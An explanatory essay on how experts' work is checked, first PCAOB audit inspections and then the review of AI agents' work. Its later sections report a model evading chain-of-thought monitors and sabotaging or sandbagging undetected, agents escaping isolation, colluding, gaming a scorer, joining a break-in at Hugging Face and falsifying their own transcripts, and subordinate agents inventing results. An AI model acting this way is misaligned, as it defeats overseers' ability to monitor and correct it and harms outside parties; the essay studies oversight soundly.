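A hospital usually learns of a bad operation because a patient comes to harm, but a bad audit may do no visible harm, since a company's accounts can be correct even if the auditor barely looked at them. Somebody has to read the auditors' files to find out how good the audits are. The PCAOB's inspectors do this for companies listed in the United States.

### What an auditor claims

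When an auditor gives a company a clean opinion, she states that its accounts present its finances fairly in all material respects. An error is material if it could change a reasonable investor's decisions. She claims only reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence. She gets it by testing samples of transactions, confirming balances with banks and customers, and questioning managers' estimates. At many larger companies, she also gives an opinion on internal control, the company's safeguards against errors and fraud, such as a rule that two people must approve each large payment.

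Suppose 2% of companies prepare accounts with a material error. An auditor who signs every opinion without doing any work will be right 98% of the time, and one who finds and corrects three errors in four will be right 99.5% of the time. With ten clients, the idle auditor has an 82% chance of signing no wrong opinions in a year. A wrong opinion may never come to light unless the company collapses or an employee speaks up.

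Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, which gives auditors a reason not to press managers too hard. American audit firms reviewed one another's work until 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms instead. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget and standards.

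### From selection to public report

The PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies every year, and most others at least once every three years. PCAOB *2025 Inspection Procedures* sets out the steps of an inspection. In an invented example, an auditor checked a software company's sales by testing contracts from a list its managers gave her, but never checked that the list was complete.

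The inspectors choose the audit, partly by risk and partly at random, and then choose which parts of it to read, in this case revenue. The firm has no say in either choice. The inspectors read the work papers, interview the audit team, and find no sign that anyone checked the list. They discuss this with the firm, look at any further documents it produces, and then send it a comment form describing the problem. The firm can reply in writing, for example by arguing that another test covered the same risk.

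If the reply doesn't persuade the PCAOB, the finding goes into a draft report. The firm then has 30 days to challenge the draft with the board, and 30 days after the final report to ask the SEC to review it. The SEC can refuse, and under its rules can overturn a finding only if the finding is arbitrary and capricious.

The public report lists the software company's audit in Part I.A if the PCAOB believes the auditor lacked enough evidence for her opinion when she signed it. Part I.B covers other breaches of auditing standards, and Part I.C breaches of the rules that keep auditors independent of their clients. The company appears in the report as something like "Issuer C", so its shareholders don't learn that the finding is about their company.

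A Part I.A finding carries no fine and does not establish legal liability, though the inspectors can refer a serious case to the PCAOB's enforcement staff or the SEC. The firm may later do the missing test. If it finds an error, it may tell the company to correct its accounts.

The inspectors also ask why the auditor didn't check the list. If they see the same mistake in several audits, the firm's training or supervision may be at fault. The PCAOB puts this criticism in Part II of the report, which by law stays confidential if the firm fixes the problem to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. The threat of publicity gives the firm a reason to act quickly, but investors never hear about the problems it fixes.

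Some firms think the inspectors care too much about paperwork. According to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026), the audit firm RSM told the PCAOB to concentrate on whether auditors "exercised sound judgment in critical areas" and less on documentation formalities. An auditor may have checked the list and forgotten to record it, but if inspectors accepted that explanation without evidence, they could verify very little of the audit.

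### Whether inspections improve audits

Researchers can't observe audit quality directly either, so they use measurable proxies that should move with it. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect the auditors of foreign companies registered with the SEC, but some governments barred its inspectors. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) used this gap to compare auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not.

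| Measure | Result where inspectors had access | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive the next year | More warnings | Auditors may warn about sound companies to protect themselves |
| Reported material weaknesses in internal control | More weaknesses | Some companies may simply have worse controls |
| Earnings management, or accounting choices that flatter a company's profits | Less | Researchers must infer it from the accounts, where real changes in a business can look similar |

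The two groups of auditors did not observably differ before inspections began, so the barred countries probably hadn't had worse auditors all along. The later difference appeared whether or not a country had its own audit regulator. Something else could still have changed in one group around when inspections started, but excessive caution, for example, would not obviously explain all three results.

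Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, looked at investors instead. When a company announces unexpectedly high profits, its share price usually rises, and it should rise further if investors believe the figures. The researchers estimated an earnings response coefficient, which is the *b* in

*change in share price = a + b × earnings surprise*.

If profits beat expectations by 1% of a company's market value and the shares rise 2%, *b* is about 2. If investors come to trust the accounts more, the same surprise might raise the shares by 3%.

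Other reforms also followed Enron, so comparing *b* before and after 2002 would prove little about the effect of inspections. Gipper and colleagues relied instead on inspections having reached different companies at different times. They compared clients of the large American audit firms with foreign companies that also traded in the United States but whose auditors the PCAOB had not yet begun to inspect. They also compared clients of small audit firms with one another, since the PCAOB had spread those firms' first inspections over three years. In both comparisons, share prices responded more strongly to earnings after inspections began, mainly at profitable companies.

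The increase was even stronger at companies exempt from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's separate requirement that auditors test internal controls, so those tests are unlikely to be the cause. Trading around companies' annual reports also rose, which fits with investors taking the reports more seriously.

The share price reflects what investors believe, and investors don't see the auditors' files. They might have trusted the accounts more just because they knew somebody was inspecting the audits, even if the audits were no better. Gipper held a research fellowship at the PCAOB and Leuz advised it, which is another reason for some caution, though the researchers say they have not shown that the benefits exceed the costs.

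Neither study counts the errors that auditors missed in accounts. But the two use different measures and comparisons and find effects in the same direction, which is better evidence than exists for most of the checks on doctors. Both examine the effect of introducing inspections, so they provide little evidence on whether stricter or more frequent inspections would improve audits further.

### When a firm knows which files will be read

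KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had done badly in several years of inspections. According to a 2019 SEC order, whose facts KPMG admitted, senior people at the firm obtained the PCAOB's confidential lists of audits it planned to inspect. They then had colleagues review and revise work papers for some of those audits after the firm had signed its opinions. KPMG reported the leak to the regulators in 2017 and dismissed the people involved. It paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its auditors on training exams.

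The case suggests that inspections matter to firms, since people took such a risk to improve the results. It also shows how a firm can improve its inspection results without improving its audits. Suppose a firm performs 1,000 audits, 200 of them deficient, and inspectors choose 64 at random. They should find about 13 deficient files. If the firm learns beforehand which audits were chosen and repairs those 13 files, the inspectors will report a deficiency rate of zero while 187 other audits are still deficient.

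One scandal can't show how often firms do this. But a firm doesn't need a stolen list if it can guess which audits the inspectors will choose. If inspectors always looked at regional banks, a firm could put its best people on those audits and neglect the rest. Random selection makes the inspectors' choices harder to guess.

### A sharp fall in deficiencies

The four largest firms, the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market. The table shows the share of their inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), and those for 2025 come from Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

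| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Inspectors found many more deficiencies elsewhere. The staff update estimates that 39% of all audits inspected in 2024 were deficient. The PCAOB inspects the smaller firms outside the global networks, both American and foreign, only every three years, and 61% of their inspected audits were deficient.

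Ernst & Young says its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, which included using more AI and redesigning its work so that teams concentrate on the hardest judgements. In 2025, the PCAOB's staff attributed the previous year's improvement to changes at the larger firms, which had made teams work together on site for part of each week, trained junior staff more and tightened supervision. These explanations are plausible, but neither Ernst & Young nor the PCAOB's staff tested them.

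George Kramer, a lawyer who worked in the PCAOB's general counsel's office for 12 years, doubts that better auditing explains the whole fall. In a September 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, he asked whether the regulator had become more lenient. He estimates that if earlier trends had continued, the Big Four's rate in 2025 would have been between 14% and 17%. He also calculates that a fall as large as the one from 20% to 8% would happen by chance only about once in 14,000 times. That calculation treats the audits as random samples, which they aren't, so a change in how inspectors chose audits could also have lowered the rate.

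Kramer also notes that the four reports have different dates, though a year earlier they all had the same one. The PCAOB dated the Deloitte and KPMG reports 21 May 2026, the PricewaterhouseCoopers report 12 June and the Ernst & Young report 22 July, then released them together in August. The dates may differ because some firms challenged their draft reports and persuaded the board to remove findings. The law firm King & Spalding had told clients there had "never been a better time" to try. The PCAOB had published a staff study explaining the improvement in 2024, but when Kramer wrote, it had published nothing similar about the larger improvement in 2025.

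Kramer calls his argument speculative, though he thinks it even more speculative to credit the whole fall to better auditing at four firms at once. The PCAOB's new board members took office in February 2026, after inspectors had reviewed these audits in 2025, so the members could have removed findings from draft reports but could not have told inspectors what to look for. But the staff had already spent part of 2025 under threat, because the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, though the Senate later removed that provision.

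Audits probably did improve somewhat. The Big Four's rate had already fallen from 26% to 20% under the previous board, which had complained publicly about poor audits. The rates at the next two firms also fell, from 48% to 33% at Grant Thornton and from 60% to 34% at BDO. Competition among firms to improve might explain the drop at those two, as might a gentler regulator, but a billion dollars at Ernst & Young can't.

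Counting the comment forms that inspectors wrote, and how many of them led to published findings, would help settle the matter. If inspectors raised as many problems as before but the board published fewer, the change happened at the PCAOB. The law keeps those records confidential. Kramer suggests that the committees of directors who oversee companies' audits ask their auditors for the records, and thinks Congress could probably demand them too.

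### Auditors who oversee auditors

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Inspecting experts carries a particular risk of capture because the people best able to judge an audit have usually spent their careers at audit firms. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, worked at Ernst & Young for forty years, according to the SEC's announcement of the new board (2026). The SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on some challenges to inspection findings, is a former partner there. Kramer notes that Ernst & Young improved by far the most of the Big Four and asks whether both men stood aside from any challenge it made. He has no evidence that either man intervened or that the firm made a challenge.

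Logothetis argues that the PCAOB needs a leader who understands auditing. He has a point, since an inspector who had never done an audit might not notice that nobody had checked the list of contracts. Hospitals ask surgeons to review one another for the same reason, although most surgeons don't approve their reviewers' budgets.

Money and politics can weaken a regulator even if nobody on its staff favours the firms. The SEC announced a 2026 budget of $362.1 million for the PCAOB, a cut of 9.4%. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the PCAOB also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. But the PCAOB gets its money mainly from a fee on listed companies and brokers, so the audit firms can't threaten to stop paying.

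Other actions by the SEC look tougher. In August 2026 it announced a new enforcement unit for accountants and auditors. The law firm Bracewell expects the unit to concentrate on repeated and serious misconduct (*The SEC's Mixed Message*, 2026). That focus could deter an auditor who knowingly helps to hide a fraud, but it would do little about one who forgot to check a list.

### One restatement in 312 audits

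Inspectors reviewed 312 audits at the six largest firms in 2025 and found 39 deficient. Only one of the 312 led a company to restate (publicly correct) its accounts. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) presents this as a sign that a deficiency seldom means investors received wrong information. If the auditor of the software company had checked the list of contracts, she would probably have found it complete.

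The other reading is that errors may go unnoticed because inspectors can't examine a company's own books, so they can't look for the software company's missing contracts.

The figure would be low even if the missing tests were important. Suppose again that 2% of companies prepare accounts with a material error, and that none of the 39 deficient audits would have caught one. On average, fewer than one of those 39 companies would then have wrong accounts. A single restatement is therefore about what one would expect whether the audits were useless or had only minor gaps in the paperwork. To find out which, somebody would have to finish the missing tests at many companies and count the errors.

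### What 64 files can show

Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had 3 deficient audits out of 64, or 4.7%. If the inspectors had chosen each firm's 64 audits at random, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) would run from 1% to 13%, so either firm's true rate could be well over twice the published one.

Comparisons between firms are uncertain for the same reason. KPMG had 8 deficient audits and Ernst & Young had 3, but if both firms had the same true rate of about 9%, a gap of at least five would appear roughly 15% of the time. Pooling the Big Four reduces the uncertainty, and their 20 deficient audits out of 256 give an interval of about 5% to 12%. But inspectors choose many audits by risk, so none of these intervals applies exactly to all of a firm's work.

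Rare faults are a harder problem. Suppose one audit in a thousand has a disastrous fault, such as an auditor who helps managers to invent sales. The chance that 64 random files include at least one of these is

*1 − 0.999^64*,

or about 6%. Reading 312 files would raise it to 27%, and a 95% chance would take about 3,000. Even this assumes that inspectors recognise the fault whenever they choose the right file, although they read only parts of each one.

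Inspectors can improve these odds by choosing risky audits, but only if disasters happen where they expect them. If an auditor falsifies a file to hide a fraud, it may also look better than an honest one. File reviews are therefore good at finding common faults, such as failing to test lists of contracts, but poor at finding the rare faults that may cost investors most.

### Inspecting the firm instead of its files

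The PCAOB now plans to focus on firms' quality-control systems, or how they train and supervise staff, accept clients and check their own work. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* reports Logothetis's argument that inspectors currently judge a firm's whole system from a small sample of audits and do little direct testing of the system. He gave the example of Marcum, an audit firm that outgrew its capacity. The SEC and PCAOB alleged that firm-wide failures had caused poor supervision and documentation in its individual audits.

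In his statement on the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment*, Logothetis added that the new approach would hold a firm's leaders accountable for the conditions in which their staff work. He hoped to begin a pilot in 2027 and adopt the approach fully in 2028. Many audit firms support the plan.

The sampling problem partly supports this argument. Inspectors who read 64 files will probably miss the one audit in a thousand with a disastrous fault. But they could check whether the firm investigates risky clients before accepting them, and whether it protects junior staff who report a partner. Safeguards like these apply to every audit, including the ones inspectors never read.

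Investor groups and unions have objected. The Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2026) and nine other organisations argue that Congress meant inspectors to review particular audits, and that without such reviews nobody can tell whether a quality-control system works. A firm's staff can ignore an excellent written policy on testing lists of contracts, just as a hospital can retrain every nurse without making its patients safer.

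They also warn that investors would learn less. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act keeps quality-control findings confidential if the firm fixes them within 12 months, so a regulator that found more quality-control problems and fewer deficient audits would publish less. The PCAOB can't change that rule itself.

The new approach relies on a standard, QC 1000, which sets out how firms must run their quality-control systems and evaluate them each year. In September, the PCAOB (2026) adopted amendments to it that cut firms' costs. Firms will no longer need an External QC Function, which would have brought independent judgement to these evaluations. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* reports that some firms had struggled to find qualified people for the role, but members of the PCAOB's own investor advisory group said that some independent challenge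 was essential. The amendments also require firms to keep records of their quality-control systems for five years instead of seven, which could make failures harder to reconstruct if their effects appear late.

*SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the SEC approved the amendments to QC 1000 on 2 November 2026. The standard takes effect on 15 December.

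How well the new inspections work will depend largely on how many files inspectors still read. Logothetis says inspectors will keep reviewing a baseline of individual audits to see how each system works in practice. In Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), he suggests they might review more audits than they do now, using the firms' own assessments to find risky clients. That could catch more deficient audits, but a firm would then help choose which of its files the inspectors read.

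A random sample would avoid this, and it wouldn't have to be huge to test a firm's system usefully. If inspectors read 64 random files and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the firm's audits had a detectable deficiency. With 30 files, they could only be confident that the rate was below about 10%, and that limit is higher than the Big Four's published rate for 2025.

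## Reconstructing what an AI system did

The reviewer of an AI system's work can have much fuller records than an audit inspector, who sees only what the auditor kept on file, or a hospital investigator, who depends partly on what the nurse remembers. Much of this work now comes from agents, AI models that carry out a task over many steps by running programs, searching the web and reading the results. The software around an agent usually saves these steps in a transcript, so a reviewer can see each command and its result.

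### Evidence that no surgeon could provide

The transcript often includes the agent's reasoning too, because many current models write notes on what to do next before they act, which researchers call a chain of thought. The agent writes these notes before the outcome, whereas a surgeon explaining her decision after a patient has died may be influenced by hindsight. A reviewer can also judge each of the agent's decisions before reading what followed, which is hard to arrange with a hospital file.

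Reviewers may also be able to rerun the same model from the same point to test what caused an outcome, which they can't do with a patient. Suppose an agent deletes a customer database after a user gives it a vague instruction. A reviewer restores everything to the moment before that instruction, then runs the agent 100 times with the original wording and 100 times with a clearer one. It deletes the database in 30 runs with the original wording and 3 with the clearer one. By the arithmetic used earlier for the delayed cancer diagnosis, there is a 90% chance (27 in 30) that the vague wording caused the original deletion.

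But the developer must have kept that version of the model, and someone must rebuild whatever the agent was dealing with. Rebuilding a database is fairly easy, but recreating a negotiation with a supplier is much harder because the supplier would have to give the same replies.

AI developers can also test far more cases than a surgeon will see in her career. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model in September, describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks would appear about 54 times in a sample of that size, whereas 64 audits of randomly chosen tasks would have a 6% chance of including one.

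### When the reasoning leaves things out

A chain of thought may not mention what led to an action. OpenAI reported that Astra's monitorability, or how well someone reading its reasoning can detect misbehaviour, was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

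OpenAI stresses that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade. It also found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text. But Astra's system card, its published safety documentation, also reports a decline on OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations, in a passage quoted by *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

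This makes OpenAI's large sample harder to interpret. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, as OpenAI's other tests suggest. But if the monitor relied partly on the chain of thought, a model that revealed less there would also have received fewer flags.

Future models may write down even less. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI's use of looped Transformers alarmed safety experts. These models pass their calculations through the same layers several times before producing each piece of text, so they can do more of their work without writing anything. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the method so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former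 OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

For now, a chain of thought is better evidence of guilt than of innocence. If an agent writes that an action is forbidden and then takes it, the reviewer has learned something important. She learns much less from the absence of such a statement, just as an unpaid malpractice claim is poor evidence that the doctor made no mistake.

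### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what a group of AI agents did. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

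The investigators had an easier standard to apply than most medical reviewers do. Each agent had instructions to attack one target using one specified weakness, so the investigators didn't need an expert to judge whether breaking into another company was acceptable. They could concentrate on what had happened and why.

They could establish most of what the agents did. They matched messages to the agents that wrote them, worked out which agents had coordinated the others, and put several days of events in order. To test how complete their records were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for each one's author in the transcripts. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced each one, and another six to a probable source.

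In an earlier version of that test, OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then provided a much fuller set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators learned only then that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. Even the fuller set can't show how common misbehaviour was among the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, because it left out those that never found the board.

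Without the chains of thought, the agents' conduct would have made little sense. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, reports in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that the agents developed a cheat for every ExploitGym task within four hours. They could have submitted the answers and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI was not running that check, but the agents spent days trying to fool it, and this effort led to the break-in.

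METR's investigators looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned looking for solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their assignment. One continued anyway, reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did.

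### Who reads thirteen hundred transcripts

The motive counts come from an AI model, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully. Transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens (words or parts of words). Even if each had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person would need about 50 hours to read one transcript and more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

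The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of which were wrong. It missed a large amount of data for one early chart, and nobody noticed for some time.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted harmful code with an innocent-looking description. The first copy of GPT-5.6 Sol to review the submission did not make clear that it was deceptive. A second copy thought the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission.

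GPT-5.6 Sol had a further conflict of interest, since about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. A model from another company might have been a useful check, although it could share some of the same blind spots.

The agents' tampering is another source of doubt. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false records of some commands or their results. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. If agents had gone on to anything more ambitious, the investigators would have expected to see some intermediate cases, but a successful falsification might leave no trace.

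Nobody could settle these questions by running the agents again, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind about 95% of them after the incident. The investigators couldn't test, for example, whether an agent would still have joined the break-in if its assigned task had been possible. (ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be attacked in the specified way.) Even with the model, rerunning an agent would have required recreating the messages of hundreds of others.

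### An investigation on the developer's terms

OpenAI held all the evidence and set many of the terms. It chose the dates the investigation would cover, and METR agreed to limit its work to seven questions, which left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought.

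METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. METR accepted no payment, and it praised OpenAI for answering questions and supplying more data on request. But it acknowledges that some of its drafting and editing decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, a concern that any investigator who needs an invitation is likely to share.

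The PCAOB's inspectors don't need an invitation from the firms they inspect. One commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted something similar for AI, with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The commenter thought that if companies would not agree to this, legislators should consider requiring it after sufficiently serious incidents.

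A fuller investigation would also take longer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and ask whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months. It would be like asking why the epidural tubing fitted the wrong line, whereas most of the six days were spent establishing who had connected it.

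### Papers judged by people who knew the question

Research is harder to review than a break-in, because a bad paper may break no rules. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) addressed this by using reviewers who had already worked on the same problem. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given unfamiliar data. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

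The agents couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them. The graders had spent months on the questions and knew which approaches were promising. They gave the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no signal of that kind could work. A reader who knew less about the subject might have accepted that conclusion.

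The agents' logs helped to explain the poor papers. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The logs also showed five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent caught all five, so a reviewer with only the finished papers would not have known about them.

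Each agent could also send its drafts to a copy of the model acting as a referee. This referee never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts but gave them no more prominence than minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When a more lenient outside AI tool recommended accepting some early drafts, both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

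This experiment can't show whether the AI referee was a good judge, because both papers were bad and a referee that rejected everything would have done just as well. Testing the AI referee, like testing medical reviewers, would require mixing in good work.

Even with complete logs, the research team disagreed about why the agents failed. Some members blamed a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents had reasoned badly or become stuck on an early conclusion. The team repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures, which makes it less likely that the original software caused them. But the new agent started from the beginning, so the repeat could not show which decision had ruined the first attempt.

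Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. They also co-wrote the study, whose core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed all this and published the expert reviews for others to judge.

Blind review would remove some of these biases, but its decisions are inconsistent and developers can report them selectively. NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. These figures imply a kappa of about 0.33, slightly worse than the 0.37 for anaesthetists judging malpractice claims. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce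 only the ones that are accepted. Kirgis and colleagues avoided both problems by using graders who knew the question well and reporting every result, but each review takes an expert days.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians face the same shortage of qualified readers. In early 2026, a group of them set a challenge called First Proof, with ten research problems they had solved but not published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at all ten and notes that they are hard to verify without expert review. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that the company first claimed six solutions were probably correct, then withdrew its claim about one.

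Mathematical proofs can be checked in a way that medical decisions can't. If someone writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before, regardless of who wrote the proof or what the chain of thought said. The check covers only the finished proof, but its result doesn't depend on luck.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026, included a Lean version of each proof. OpenAI said that its model had generated the mathematical arguments, that its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean versions, and that the company took responsibility for their correctness.

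A person still has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes of a certain kind, but writes a definition of "prime" that accidentally includes every odd number. Lean could accept the proof, but it wouldn't show anything about primes. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a commentary on the August release, also distinguishes a valid proof from an answer to the question that matters. A mathematician still has to check the definitions and the final statement, but this usually takes much less time than checking the whole argument.

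In October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many had Lean proofs, and The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without one could contain errors. If one specialist checked all 722 by hand at a rate of one a week, the work would take about 14 years. Most of that work is unnecessary for the results with Lean proofs, but the others have to wait for qualified readers, and that wait grows as models write more manuscripts. One of the six First Proof solutions claimed for an earlier model was withdrawn, but that is too small a sample, and from a different model, to estimate how many of these manuscripts are wrong.

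Formal proofs are also weak evidence of how reliable the model is. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had claimed to spend less than $2,000 on each of the ten August results, without saying how many problems it had tried and failed to solve at that price. Any failures wouldn't make the ten theorems less true, but someone deciding whether to trust the model's next unformalised proof would want to know whether it had solved ten problems out of 12 or ten out of 1,000.

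Programmers can sometimes prove that software meets a written specification, but few other kinds of expert work have a formal test. Nobody knows how to write a specification that would settle whether a radiologist should have ordered a second scan, for example.

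## Reviewing AI work that no one can yet judge

A computer can check a formal proof as soon as someone writes it, but people judge most other work partly by its outcome. For some AI work, that won't be enough. The outcome may come too late to correct the system that did the work, or it may be irreversible. Reviewers may also see the outcome and still not understand the work well enough to judge it.

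### Late, irreversible or incomprehensible

Suppose a city uses an AI system to plan its flood defences for the next thirty years. The system underestimates how fast the ground under a barrier will sink, and the barrier fails in the thirtieth year. The city can build another one, but if the same system has been designing 100 barriers a year for other cities, about 3,000 now have the same fault, compared with about 100 if the fault had shown within a year.

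A safety assessment can go wrong much faster. Suppose an AI company wrongly concludes that a new model is safe to release, and within a week the model has copied itself to computers the company doesn't control. Reviewers may be able to find the exact mistake in the assessment, but finding it won't bring those copies under the company's control.

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people want, described a different problem on the 80,000 Hours podcast. An AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse and permanently give up much of what AI could do for them. If they build it and it finds a new particle, they still don't know whether the theory behind the design is right or the machine worked for some other reason, so they are hardly better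 able to judge the next design.

A piece of work can have more than one of these problems. If the barrier's failure drowns people, it is irreversible as well as late. But the problems need different remedies. Faster feedback would have saved most of the 3,000 barriers, while the safety assessment needed a reliable check before the release, and neither remedy would help physicists who can't follow the theory.

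### When later correction is enough

In 2021 Christiano described low-stakes situations, in which developers could rely on correcting an AI system later. He defined these as situations where no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about the system's average performance over a long period.

Suppose a bakery chain uses a system to decide how much bread to deliver to each shop. A bad decision wastes a few loaves, the shop reports them the next day, and the developer retrains the system on the results. If a rival bakery opens nearby, the system will send too much bread for a while and then adjust. Nobody needs to foresee the rival's opening, because the mistakes made in the meantime cost little.

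Let *ρ* be the most that a single decision can cost, *k* the delay before the developer can retrain the system on the results, counted in decisions, and *T* the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is to keep the system's total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, within a constant multiple of

*ρ × k × √T*.

If the system makes 100 times as many decisions, this limit rises only tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth of what it was. Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for simpler learning problems but not for the neural networks behind modern AI. Christiano thought the experiments he knew of were consistent with something similar.

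The formula also shows where the argument stops working. A fault that takes thirty years to appear makes *k* enormous, and a decision to release a dangerous model makes *ρ* enormous. If nobody understands the work, the developer has no reliable score for retraining the system, and the formula doesn't apply. Christiano warned that even if every change were small and slow, things could get worse over thousands of steps that people didn't understand.

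Many small decisions can also add up to a large one. If 100,000 copies of an agent install the same flawed software update in one afternoon, no single installation matters much, but the developer can't retrain the agent in time to prevent the damage. Christiano therefore required that all the world's AI systems together be unable to seize control or corrupt their own training before people could correct them. He set this condition to separate the problem of scoring an AI system's work correctly from the problem of preventing sudden disasters, and he didn't claim that real AI systems meet it.

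### How honest research could clear a dangerous model

Some researchers hope to use AI agents for more and more of alignment research, the work of making later AI systems safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute explain how this could lead a company to release a dangerous model even if no agent sabotages the research.

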